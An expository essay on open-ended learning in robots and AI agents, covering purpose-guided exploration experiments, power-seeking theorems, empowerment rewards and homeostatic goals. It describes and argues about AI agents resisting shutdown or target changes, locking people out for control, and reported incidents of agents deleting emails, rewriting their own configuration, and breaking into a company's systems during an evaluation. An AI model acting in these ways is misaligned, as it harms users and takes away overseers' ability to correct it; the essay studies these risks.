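A designer who has decided how much a robot may learn must still decide what it should learn about. This hardly matters in a laboratory with a few blocks on a table, because a curious robot soon tries everything and will probably learn whatever skills the user later asks for. A house, however, offers practically unlimited things to learn. Baldassarre and colleagues worry that a robot guided only by its learning drives will become absorbed in whatever it finds interesting. It may then learn a little about everything but be unable to do the jobs its owner gives it. It may also explore things it should leave alone, such as a personal bag.

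*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) contrasts rules, which specify what a system will do, with general heuristics, which leave open what goals the system will set itself. This openness makes open-ended learning hard to direct, but it also lets a robot pick up abilities that its designer did not foresee.

Baldassarre and colleagues write the aim of open-ended learning as an objective with the same two phases as the competition for simulated robots. What counts is the robot's average performance on tasks drawn at random from the environment after it has explored freely:

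$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a \mid s,g,\theta)}\,R(g)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the robot's controller, $g$ is a goal drawn from the distribution $\tau$, $\pi$ is the robot's policy for pursuing that goal, and $R(g)$ is the total reward for its performance.

The distribution $\tau$ covers everything anyone could ask for in that environment, which is far more than any one owner wants. Suppose a house allows 100 tasks, each takes ten hours to master, and the robot has 100 hours. The robot masters none if it spends one hour on each, so suppose it masters ten instead. It then scores 10 percent, whether those ten involve fruit or curtains. But an owner who only asks for the ten fruit tasks would get perfect results from a robot that had practised with fruit and nothing useful from one that had practised with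 curtains.

### Purposes, desires and goals

The framework that Baldassarre and colleagues propose has three levels: people, the robot, and its surroundings.

A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as fruit sorted into different containers, without reference to any particular kitchen. Formally, it is a region in a space. For "some apples in a basket on the table", one axis could be the number of apples in the basket and the other the basket's distance from the table. A utility function gives every point in this space a value, and the purpose consists of the points whose value is not zero. Negative values define an avoidance purpose, such as not hurting anyone.

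The robot has desires, which are its internal versions of purposes. Hardwired desires are called needs, and they can be homeostatic, like the charged battery, or epistemic, like the set of fruit images. Desires that the robot learns from a user are called missions. Baldassarre and colleagues also allow social needs, for example in a museum robot that has to keep visitors engaged.

The surroundings determine which goals satisfy a desire. Sorted fruit might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, but apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. To get from the mission to a goal, the robot could identify the objects in view, check which are fruit and which are containers, and imagine a sorted arrangement.

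Baldassarre and colleagues define alignment through states of the world, which is suitable because a robot and its owner have different senses. A purpose and a desire are aligned if they specify the same states in every environment. The match can be partial. Suppose ten arrangements of the kitchen would satisfy the owner, and the robot's mission includes eight of them plus two with fruit in the bin. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest measuring such overlaps and weighting them by utility, which makes sense because putting fruit in the bin may be much worse than missing an acceptable arrangement.

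Users also differ in how many of these states the robot has to master. Some only need the robot to reach one state that fulfils the purpose. Others want it to manage all of them, because they will choose a specific one later. If $G$ is a finite set of goals that fulfil the purpose, and $R(g)$ is now the robot's competence at each, from 0 to 1, the two objectives are

$$\max_{g \in G} R(g) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} R(g)$$

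Suppose the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time at putting apples in the bowl and pears in the basket, but 10 percent of the time the other way round. It scores 0.9 on the first objective and 0.5 on the second. The second objective is essentially the two-phase objective with the tests restricted to what the user might ask for. The robot still has many things to learn, all related to fruit.

A weakness of this definition of alignment is that it compares states and ignores how the robot reaches them. A robot that smashes a jar to get at the plums may still end up with sorted fruit. The designer can rate states with broken jars lower, or penalize the act of smashing, but must first anticipate that the robot might smash jars.

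### Built in or learned from people

This framework treats a built-in learning drive as one kind of need, alongside the need to charge the battery, so it doesn't contrast needs with learning drives. Baldassarre and colleagues still sort desires into extrinsic, social and intrinsic ones, but they say these classes are blurred and may overlap. They distinguish more sharply between what the designer builds in and what the robot learns from people. In *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro had kept their main division closer to the traditional one, separating operational drives (for survival and purpose) from cognitive drives (for exploring and for exploiting what the robot knows).

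Both designers and users can give a robot goals that are about learning and goals that are not. A designer can build in a need for charge or a need for novelty, and a user can ask for sorted fruit or ask the robot to learn all it can about handling fruit.

The source of a reward affects who can correct it and how it can go wrong. A need stays as the designer wrote it, even if it doesn't suit the household. A mission can change when the user's wishes change, but the robot may misunderstand those wishes. A robot can acquire missions only if it has a built-in need or mechanism for finding out what its user wants.

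The division doesn't separate rewards that have a limit from those that don't, because utility may keep rising with each apple added to the basket, whether a designer or a user supplied the purpose. "Need" here even covers any algorithm that the robot can't modify as it learns, such as a reflex for avoiding obstacles.

### An experiment with coloured cubes

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of the framework. They started from LEXA, an existing open-ended learning system that learns a model of its surroundings and trains two policies. One explores and gets reward where several networks' predictions of what will happen next differ, a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. The other learns to reach goals, which are images from the robot's own experience.

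Cartoni and colleagues added a way for a user to focus the exploration. The user speaks a purpose, such as "Learn to manipulate blue objects", and software converts it to text. An object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model picks the objects on the list that are relevant to the purpose. The robot arm starts each attempt near one of these. The exploring policy gets two extra rewards, one whenever the gripper is within 15 centimetres of the object and one whenever the object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height. Each counts as much as the novelty reward.

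The robot was a simulated arm in the middle of a table, surrounded by a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. The purpose concerned either blue or green objects, so the red cube was always a distraction. The researchers tested the robot on 24 goals: 6 arm postures, 2 reaching goals, 8 pushing goals, and 8 that required putting a cube in the correct box. They compared it with plain LEXA and with their own version of ALAN, a successor to LEXA whose code was not available. ALAN also starts near objects, but it gets reward for changing its surroundings. Plain LEXA had nine training runs, and every other condition had three.

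The guided robot did significantly better than both other systems with the cube that matched the purpose. It learned to put the cube in a box, which the others had not begun to learn. The guided robot lost some performance with the cube that didn't match, and all the systems did about equally well on postures. Cartoni and colleagues show the success rates only in a chart.

They point out that the robot got better at pushing and placing without a direct reward for either, and take this as a sign of open-ended learning. But lifting a cube is a large part of putting it in a box, so much of the gain may come from the reward for lifting. A robot rewarded for lifting any cube, without a purpose, would have been a useful comparison. The language model's task was also easy, since it only had to pick out the blue or green cube from a short list. The experiment shows that a purpose can focus learning,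 but with so few runs on one simulated table, it provides little evidence of how well this would work in a house.

The added rewards also don't fade, unlike the novelty reward. An arm that holds the cube in the air collects both added rewards at every step. This could waste practice time, but it wouldn't change the objective of the policy that learns to reach goals.

A designer could instead use a language model to select interesting tasks, given what the agent can already do. In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues proposed a method called OMNI that does this and also uses learning progress to find tasks of suitable difficulty. OMNI partly addresses a problem that Sigaud and colleagues left open, which is how to rule out goals that are new but trivial. However, the model's choices reflect what people in general find worth learning, so it might direct the robot towards recipes when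 the owner only wants sorted fruit. A purpose is better at excluding what this owner doesn't need, but the owner has to know roughly what they will ask for.

### Who decides between desires?

The kitchen robot may have a low battery, unsorted fruit and an unexplored cupboard all at once. Baldassarre and colleagues sketch two ways for it to choose which to deal with. Under a strict ranking, it must satisfy its higher desires beyond some threshold before it attends to lower ones. Under the more flexible method, it chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on its current priorities. These priorities can change with how well each desire is satisfied and how likely the robot is to succeed.

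Suppose the priorities are 2 for charging, 1 for sorting and 0 for exploring, and the probabilities are proportional to $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$. The robot then charges 67 percent of the time, sorts 24 percent and explores 9 percent. Choosing by these probabilities is fine when the battery is half full, but a strict ranking is clearly better for a desire not to hurt people.

The framework doesn't specify who sets the priorities. A designer may want safety to count for more in a house with children, and two users may give the robot conflicting missions. Someone has to decide what matters more before that decision can be expressed as numerical weights on the signals.

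Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, leave the decision to a language model. Their agent gives fixed weights to seven values adapted from a psychological theory of human values, such as stimulation, achievement and stewardship. The language model proposes subgoals and criticises its own proposals, and a conventional planner works out the actions and rejects subgoals it can't reach. The score for a sequence of actions is the weighted sum of the gains in each value. If bodily security has a weight of 0.6 and stewardship 0.4, a meal that adds 5 to bodily security gets a score of 3, and tidying that adds 10 to stewardship gets a score of 4, so the agent tidies before it eats.

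Zhang and colleagues report that their agent showed coherent long-term behaviour in a simulated household, which they did not see in agents driven only by instructions or needs. But the weights describe the agent's own persona rather than what an owner wants. Zhang and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the agent can act without supervision. In a household robot, whoever chooses the weights would still have to solve the alignment problem.

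### When the robot learns the wrong mission

A robot can infer a mission from examples, but the examples may fit several missions. If it has seen green apples in a bowl and yellow pears in a basket, it may conclude that fruit should be sorted by type or by colour, and the difference won't show until someone buys, say, yellow apples. Stating the mission in words avoids some of this ambiguity, because the same sentence can express both the owner's purpose and the robot's mission. Baldassarre and colleagues note that the owner and the robot may still understand the sentence differently. For example, only one of them might count tomatoes as fruit.

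In their formal definition, a mission contains only points that correspond to the user's purpose, and the mission inherits the utility of those points. This describes a mission that the robot has learned correctly, but doesn't explain how the robot or anyone else would notice a mistake.

*From Language to Drives* (2026) uses language models and vision-language models to turn a user's stated purpose into missions and drives, then uses the user's feedback to keep them in line with what the user meant. The paper reports valid missions and behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot, which is a step beyond the simulated cubes. However, a mission can be valid, meaning the robot can carry it out, and still differ from what the user had in mind.

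A wrong mission also affects what the robot learns. In the cube experiment, a robot trained for green cubes did somewhat worse with the blue cube than an unguided robot. This gives a rough idea of what would happen if a robot misheard "blue" as "green". If the owner corrects the mission later, the robot may have less relevant skill to build on than if it had never had a mission.

### Wasted effort or harm

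The experiment measured whether the robot used its practice time well, but it didn't test whether a purpose keeps a robot away from things it should leave alone, because nothing on the table could break and the red cube was harmless. *Position* (2026) includes loss of predictability and emergent misalignment among its concerns about open-ended agents, and better use of practice time would not necessarily prevent these.

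Relevance to a purpose can even make harm more likely. For example, a guest's bag with a banana in it is relevant to a robot with a mission about fruit, but of no special interest to one learning about light switches. The two-phase objective does not discourage harm during learning either, because it scores only the later tests. A robot that breaks twenty glasses while learning to carry them scores the same as one that learns equally well with plastic cups.

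Avoidance purposes address harm more directly. Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a user who asks a robot to visit people during the day. The robot also approaches someone asleep at night, because nothing in its mission penalizes this. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night. If the robot visits the sleeper and earns the full recharging reward, it gets −9 in total.

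The user adds the penalty only after seeing the robot make the mistake. A large enough reward can also outweigh a fixed penalty, as with the flat battery. If opening the guest's bag carries a penalty of 10 but gives access to fruit with a reward of 11, the robot gains by opening it. A strict ranking with safety and privacy at the top would prevent this, provided the robot recognises that the bag belongs to someone. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that purposes could also help robots respect human values and conventions, but they leave that wider problem outside their article's scope.

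## What could go wrong when a capable agent has open-ended drives

A kitchen robot that opens a guest's bag out of curiosity is mostly a nuisance, but an agent with the same kind of reward that could run laboratories, write its own software and trade on markets might do far more damage. People give at least four reasons to worry. Learning may compete with what people value, the agent may never stop seeking more resources, a reward for control may make influence its final goal, and people may be unable to predict what it will do next. These arguments have different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

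All of these arguments except the one about prediction assume that the agent ends up wanting roughly what it is rewarded for, which training doesn't guarantee.

### Learning in competition with human values

Byrnes gives the simplest argument. When learning conflicts with what people want, an agent that values learning enough for its own sake will sometimes choose to learn anyway. His example is an AI that finds him in a burning house. It cares about his welfare but is also curious about what people say and do when they are on fire, so it is torn about whether to save him.

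The kitchen robot could face a similar choice when a pan of oil starts to smoke. Turning off the hob earns a reward of 5 for preventing damage. The robot has never seen an oil fire, and watching one would improve its predictions enough to earn 6, so it leaves the hob on and watches. A second fire would earn a smaller learning reward, but the first could already destroy the kitchen.

A commenter objected that curiosity would help in a fire, because the AI has to be curious enough to consider every possible way to rescue someone. Byrnes replied that this concerns capability, or whether the AI would succeed if it tried to save him, while he was asking whether it would try. An AI that wants to save him will consider many options anyway, because that makes a rescue more likely.

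A better objection is that a capable agent would understand how bad it is to let people burn. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models don't interpret goals as crudely as older systems did, but a model's answers in a conversation are weak evidence of how it will act during a long task. An agent can also understand a value without sharing it. Byrnes points out that high-functioning sociopaths often understand honour very well but don't find it motivating.

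A curious AI might not protect people even if it found them interesting. A biologist can find mice fascinating and still dissect them, and people may be most informative in situations they would hate.

Designers can reduce the risk by giving the learning reward a small weight, or by using a priority rule that puts safety first. These methods work best for harms the designer has anticipated, such as kitchen fires. Byrnes's argument is convincing because its conclusion is modest: if an agent has two final goals, they will sometimes conflict. The argument doesn't establish how serious the conflicts will be, which depends on the weight of the learning reward and on what the agent can do.

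### No point at which the agent has enough

A second argument is that an open-ended learning drive always gives an agent a reason to acquire more resources. The drive rewards every gain in knowledge, and outside a closed environment such as a kitchen, there is practically always more to learn. Computers, energy, instruments and money all help the agent learn faster, so people who own these resources or want to limit its access to them are obstacles to its learning.

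This is a special case of instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals are useful for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his main examples: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. It adds keeping one's options open, which later writers emphasise. An agent that wants to prove a theorem or make paperclips will usually do better if it stays switched on, knows more and has more computers.

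Even a paperclip maker wants knowledge as a means to its goal, but the value of knowledge as a means often falls quickly as the agent learns more. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that could end up in any of five final states, each with a random reward. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. An agent that knows how to reach three of the states can choose the best of them and gets 3/4 on average, and one that can reach all five gets 5/6. In general, knowing how to reach $n$ states gives $n/(n+1)$, so the tenth state adds less than 0.01. An agent whose final goal is knowledge, with a reward of 1 for each discovery, gains as much from the tenth as from the first.

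The main objection is that the agent has to pay for resources. Suppose the first computer adds 1 to the agent's learning reward, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and paying for each one lowers its total reward by 0.01. The agent stops at about 100 computers, although its learning reward has no upper limit. If paying for each one lowers the total by only 0.001, it stops at about 1,000. The drive alone doesn't set a stopping point, so an agent that can take computers without paying may not stop at all. The objection therefore holds only as long as people can make the agent pay or refuse to supply it.

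A curious agent might also find an endless supply of new things with almost no effort. Byrnes's example is Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that produces very complicated patterns. An agent could simulate it internally forever and ignore the physical world. He mentions this mainly as a way a curious agent might be useless, but such an agent would also have less reason to interfere with people. It might still want a bigger computer to find deeper patterns.

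### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues turned part of the idea of instrumental convergence into mathematics. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of state $s$ to an agent that acts optimally for $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer influence it, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

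Suppose again that the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off robot stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. If the robot can stay where it is or move to one other place and stay there, it chooses the better of the two, so its power is 2/3. With nine places to choose from, its power is 9/10.

The main results show which choices are best for most reward functions. Suppose the robot can end up in the pantry, at the sink or permanently switched off, and these outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off is worth the most in two of the six orders. In the other four, a robot that cares enough about the long run should avoid it. With 100 possible outcomes, being switched off would be best in only 1 percent of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove theorems of this kind for choices in which one set of options contains a copy of another,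 under some further conditions. In many environments, therefore, avoiding shutdown is best for most reward functions.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues warn that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also give an example in which the action that leads to more power is usually not the best one. That action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, while the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3 but has a two in three chance of being best.

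Turner later wrote that he had been wrong to defend the focus on optimal policies, although he still thought the theorems interesting. He also extended them to many other ways of selecting a policy, as long as a small change could redirect the process towards a different goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that power-seeking theorems also make fairly specific assumptions about agents' goals and the choices they face. It proposes several definitions of power that are more general and argues that power is a convergent goal under each, though to different degrees.

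Thorstad argues that even if power would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *The Veto Variable*, which defends a version of instrumental convergence, similarly concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do if we know the direction of an incentive but not its strength.

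Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting outcomes. Suppose a designer replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if agents would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, we can't predict much about what they will do from the number of states.

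Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what most rearrangements of those values would favour. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it doesn't matter that one could list many more crimes than kind acts. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that the theorems leave this out. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

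The theorems add less to the case against curiosity than one might expect. They assume that reward is a fixed function of the state, whereas a curiosity reward usually depends on what the agent has learned. A designer could include the agent's knowledge in the state, but the options might then no longer contain copies of each other in the way the theorems require. We can also see why a curious agent would avoid shutdown without counting reward functions, because a switched-off agent learns nothing. Turner and colleagues mention that staying alive in Atari games helps an agent to satisfy its curiosity. The theorems don't establish how much harm an agent would do by staying switched on.

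### When control is the goal

In arguments about instrumental convergence, an agent seeks power as a means to its goal, so it will give power up when doing so serves that goal. The kitchen robot, for example, builds up charge and then uses it to sort fruit. A robot rewarded for empowerment, which measures how much its actions can influence what it later observes, seeks control for its own sake. Being switched off gives it 0 bits of empowerment, the lowest possible score.

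Other people's freedom can also lower its reward. Suppose the robot can put a bowl in any of eight places, and looks at the result an hour later. If nobody else touches the bowl, the robot has 3 bits of control. If half the time the owner moves the bowl to one of the eight places at random, the bowl is where the robot put it only 9/16 of the time, and the robot's empowerment is

$$\log_2 8 + \tfrac{9}{16}\log_2\tfrac{9}{16} + 7\times\tfrac{1}{16}\log_2\tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.8 \text{ bits}$$

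The owner makes the bowl harder to control, so the robot could gain more than 2 bits by locking the owner out of the kitchen, even if it has no hostility towards them.

The evidence so far points to a problem other than agents taking over. The agent that Mantiuk and colleagues rewarded only for empowerment stayed in its starting area. Turner and colleagues note that the usual measure of empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to consider. It can also give two states the same score even though one allows more control over the course of events.

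However, much of the agent's passivity was probably due to knowing little and not planning far ahead. Mantiuk and colleagues' agent explored most of the grid when they added a reward for information, and a capable agent would know what keys, passwords and money are for. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to give a capable agent a large reward for its own empowerment. It has little bearing on agents rewarded for other kinds of learning, which may seek control only as a means to an end.

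### Assistants that give people control

A designer can instead reward an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment. The assistant then tries to keep many outcomes within the person's reach, so it doesn't have to know what they want. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which this reward made agents helpful, while rewarding an agent for reducing a human player's empowerment made it adversarial.

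Suppose a robot tidies a shared kitchen for its owner and puts all the tools in a cupboard that only the owner can open. The owner can now bring about eight different outcomes instead of four, so the owner's empowerment rises by 1 bit. A flatmate goes from four outcomes to one, and loses 2 bits. If the robot is rewarded only for the owner's empowerment, its reward increases despite the flatmate's loss.

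*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found this kind of harm in simulated grid worlds shared by several people. Assistants trained to empower one person could greatly reduce another's influence and reward. Rewarding the assistant for empowering both people reduced the harm, but it also lowered the first person's reward. The simulations are simple, but the problem doesn't seem to depend on that, since almost any home or workplace has limited space and tools.

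People also sometimes want things that leave them with fewer options. A person who eats the last apple, sells a piano or promises to stay in one city gives up options on purpose. An assistant rewarded only for that person's empowerment has an incentive to discourage all three. Rewarding human empowerment removes the direct incentive for the assistant to gather control for itself, but the designer still has to decide whose options count and when people may give them up.

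### Behaviour that nobody has seen before

Sheth and colleagues argue in *Position* that open-ended systems are hard to make safe because they keep producing new behaviour. They use a definition with two conditions. The first is novelty:

$$\forall t<t'\;\;\exists t^*>t':\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t'})\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t^*})\big]$$

$M_t$ is an observer's understanding of the system at time $t$, $A_{t'}$ is what the system produces at a later time $t'$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the observer's prediction error. If the observer stops learning at time $t$, whatever the system produces next, it will later produce something that surprises this observer even more. The second condition, learnability, is that an observer who watches for longer predicts later products better. Television static fails this condition because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict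 it.

Suppose an inspector watches the kitchen robot for a month and certifies it as safe. In the second month the robot starts stacking plates in new ways, which she had thought fairly likely. By the sixth month it is inventing recipes with cleaning products, a possibility she had never considered. She based her certificate on behaviour that is now only a small part of what the robot does.

Sheth and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where we can at least infer from a fixed reward that high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour. With a curiosity reward, we can predict that the agent will look for something unfamiliar, but the more successful it is, the less we know about what it will find.

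New behaviour need not be harmful. Someone who plays chess against a strong program can't predict its moves, but she can be sure that it will only make legal ones. Similarly, a robot without access to cleaning products can't put them in a recipe, however inventive it is. Sheth and colleagues propose limits of this kind, such as keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe. They also acknowledge that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The formal argument therefore shows only that old tests become less informative about new behaviour. Whether that behaviour is dangerous depends on what the agent has access to.

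Their definition also contains a partial remedy, because an inspector who keeps watching can keep learning. But she may not learn fast enough. If she needs a week to check each new skill and the robot acquires ten skills a week, nine more go unchecked every week. Sheth and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. This seems plausible once a system is working at the limits of its safety checks, but they don't prove it, and better checking tools could improve safety without making the system slower or less inventive.

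The examples from practice only partly support the argument. An agent built with the software OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after the software condensed the agent's working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. This was a memory failure that could happen without any interest in novelty. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. This case is closer to the worry because the agent was changing the instructions that were supposed to guide it.

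Some researchers argue that open-ended methods make AI safer, for instance by inventing attacks that reveal weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but argue that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. Both claims can be true, because a system that invents attacks inside a test environment can be useful even if giving it internet access would be reckless.

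### Switching curiosity off

Byrnes thinks a capable agent needs a curiosity reward early in training but can probably do without it later. At first the agent knows nothing about the world or itself, so it can't work out that information would be useful. He expects designers to write curiosity into the reward function by hand, as some already do for games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, because their agents won't learn well without it. He would add a built-in tendency to attend to people and language, so that the agent doesn't spend its time on the cellular automaton Rule 110 or the shapes of clouds.

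With experience, the agent learns that seeking out information and surprises helps it get things done, so the designer can then remove the curiosity reward. An agent trying to invent a better solar cell will still read papers and run experiments because they help it do so. Byrnes compares this with reading an extremely boring book for a project. His curiosity pushes him toward almost anything else, but he reads the book anyway.

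One critic worried that an agent without curiosity would fail to update its plans, for example by overlooking a fire hose during a rescue. Byrnes answered that a sufficiently capable agent would notice that it was missing useful information and correct the problem. Byrnes compared this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero plays extremely well without a built-in drive to protect its queen, because it learns when losing the queen is bad.

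The analogy is good for an agent that already reasons well, but the proposal also requires clear results, which AlphaZero gets at the end of every game. An agent working on a ten-year research project may get none for years, and might give up a line of inquiry that curiosity would have sustained. Byrnes calls it only plausible that removing curiosity would not harm the agent's abilities.

In a discussion with Byrnes on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called curiosity and empowerment almost unavoidable for artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn and do roughly what people can). The real world mostly lacks the scores that games provide, so an agent needs another signal to learn from. The commenter argued that hunger and thirst are satisfied too quickly to train a brain. Since most long-term goals require knowledge and control, rewarding these directly teaches an agent things useful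 for almost any goal.

The commenter considers curiosity and empowerment completely unsafe on their own and would use them only to get learning started, never as an agent's final goal. Byrnes also accepts that some such reward is needed early on. They disagree mostly about which reward is necessary. Byrnes thinks a curious agent will learn to seek control as a means, while the commenter thinks prediction-based curiosity is a poor way to learn how to act and that empowerment works better.

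Another reader suggested avoiding the problem by starting with a trained language model. Such a model can acquire a great deal of knowledge about the world by learning to predict human-written text, which weakens the claim that a curiosity reward is unavoidable. It may still need an incentive to explore when it learns to act, and exploration bonuses for language models provide one.

Switching curiosity off would help most with the conflict between learning and human values. An agent that wanted information only as a means would have no reason to watch an oil fire unless it could learn something useful from it. Switching curiosity off would do much less to curb the agent's demand for resources. If its goal is to design the best possible solar cell, another experiment might always improve the design slightly, so the agent may want laboratories and computers without limit. Limiting the final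 goal is a separate remedy for this problem.

### Would the taste for learning survive?

Removing the curiosity reward doesn't by itself change the trained policy, and further training without it may or may not make the agent less curious. Suppose the kitchen robot used to earn a learning reward for opening drawers and now earns reward only for sorting fruit. If opening a drawer takes as long as sorting one piece, the robot loses a reward of 1 each time, and training gradually discourages the habit. But if the training kitchens never have more than a morning's worth of fruit, the robot loses no reward by opening drawers in the afternoon, so training does little to discourage it. The robot may leave the factory able to sort fruit well but still inclined to search through people's belongings when there is no fruit left to sort.

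No published experiment seems to have trained a capable agent with a curiosity reward, removed the reward, and checked whether the agent still gives something up for useless knowledge. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other questions. Dai and colleagues got their best results by abruptly cutting the weight of a language model's curiosity bonus during training. This suggests that useful skills can survive when a bonus is reduced, but they measured how well the model did mathematics, not how much it favored unusual answers.

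Agents can also come to value something that was never rewarded in itself. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. An agent that has always needed information to succeed might likewise come to value information, even if nobody rewarded its curiosity. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that broad training makes these mistakes rarer. That is reasonable for keys, but broad training may help less with curiosity, because information is useful in almost every environment and the agent would rarely encounter a case where seeking it doesn't help it reach its goal.

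It is also difficult to tell from an agent's behaviour why it wants information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Agents might want to understand a scorer out of curiosity or because it would help them get a high score, so the incident doesn't establish that they had an intrinsic drive to learn.

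A better test would offer an agent information that can't help with its task and require it to give up a little reward to see it. An agent that wants information only as a means should refuse, if it understands that the information is useless. But a capable agent may reasonably suspect that almost any fact could be useful one day, and it would then give up the reward whether or not it was curious.

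## Whether bounded, need-like rewards are safer

An agent with an open-ended drive always has something more to gain, so one remedy is to give it only goals that it can finish. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes building agents with several goals at once, each with a target beyond which more is harmful. His model is the living body, which needs both food and water and can't make up for a lack of one with a double helping of the other. He suggests a reward of roughly this form:

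$$R = -\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of goal $i$, $x_i^*$ is its target and $w_i$ is its weight. This formula penalizes the agent at every step for being away from its targets, unlike the homeostatic reward that is based on a fall in drive. The highest possible reward is 0.

Pihlakas claims that such an agent rests once it has met its goals, that no goal swamps the others, and that the agent accepts correction. The formula supports some of these claims more strongly than others.

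### Resting when satisfied

When the kitchen robot's battery is at its target and all the fruit is sorted, its reward is 0 and no action can raise it. Similarly, an agent told to make 100 paperclips gains nothing from making a 101st. This limit follows from the formula and is an advantage over an unlimited reward.

An agent may still act when its needs are met. A robot in that state gets the same reward for standing still as for playing with the owner's glasses, because neither changes its battery charge or the fruit. To make it rest, the designer has to add a small penalty for acting or a rule that breaks ties in favour of inaction.

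The agent is also rarely certain of staying at its targets. For an uncertain level $x$, the expected penalty has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-x^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[x]-x^*\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

Suppose the robot's target is 8 tenths of a full charge, and tomorrow's charge is equally likely to be 7 tenths or 9 tenths. The average is on target, but the expected penalty is still 1 because of the variance. The robot can therefore still gain by making its surroundings more predictable, perhaps by stopping the owner from unplugging the charger.

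### Keeping goals in balance

If the weights are equal, squaring the deviations makes the agent work on whichever goal is furthest from its target. A robot that is four tenths below its target charge and has two pieces of fruit left to sort gains 7 units of reward from the next tenth of charge and 3 from sorting a piece. Once it has gained two tenths of charge, the two goals are equally pressing.

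The balance depends on the units, however. If the designer measures charge in percent instead of tenths, the same shortage gives a penalty of 1,600 instead of 16, and the weight has to be a hundred times smaller to compensate.

A goal that the agent can't meet causes more trouble. Suppose the robot also has to keep the kitchen at 21 degrees, and a heatwave brings it to 31. Cooling the room by one degree reduces the penalty from 100 to 81, a gain of 19. That outweighs the 16 points the robot would lose by letting a full battery fall 4 tenths below its target. The formula gives most weight to the goal furthest from its target, even if the agent can't reach it. Pihlakas calls this a sort of "negative utility monster" and says that the agent must sometimes abandon such a goal, but the formula doesn't specify when.

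He also warns against balancing too often. An agent that always turned to its most urgent need might run back and forth between food and water and get too little of either. It has to tolerate some imbalance for a while, and deciding how much requires planning.

### Accepting correction

Pihlakas expects a homeostatic agent to let people change its targets. He reasons that once it reaches equilibrium, it has no strong incentive to prevent new tasks, and that it has little reason to plan far ahead if it knows its targets may change.

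The formula alone doesn't support this. Suppose the owner wants to lower the robot's charge target from 8 to 5 to make the battery last longer. If the robot judges the future by its present target, a charge of 5 will give it a reward of −9 at every step, so it has a reason to resist the change. Being satisfied doesn't remove that reason, because staying at 8 would keep its reward at 0, the maximum.

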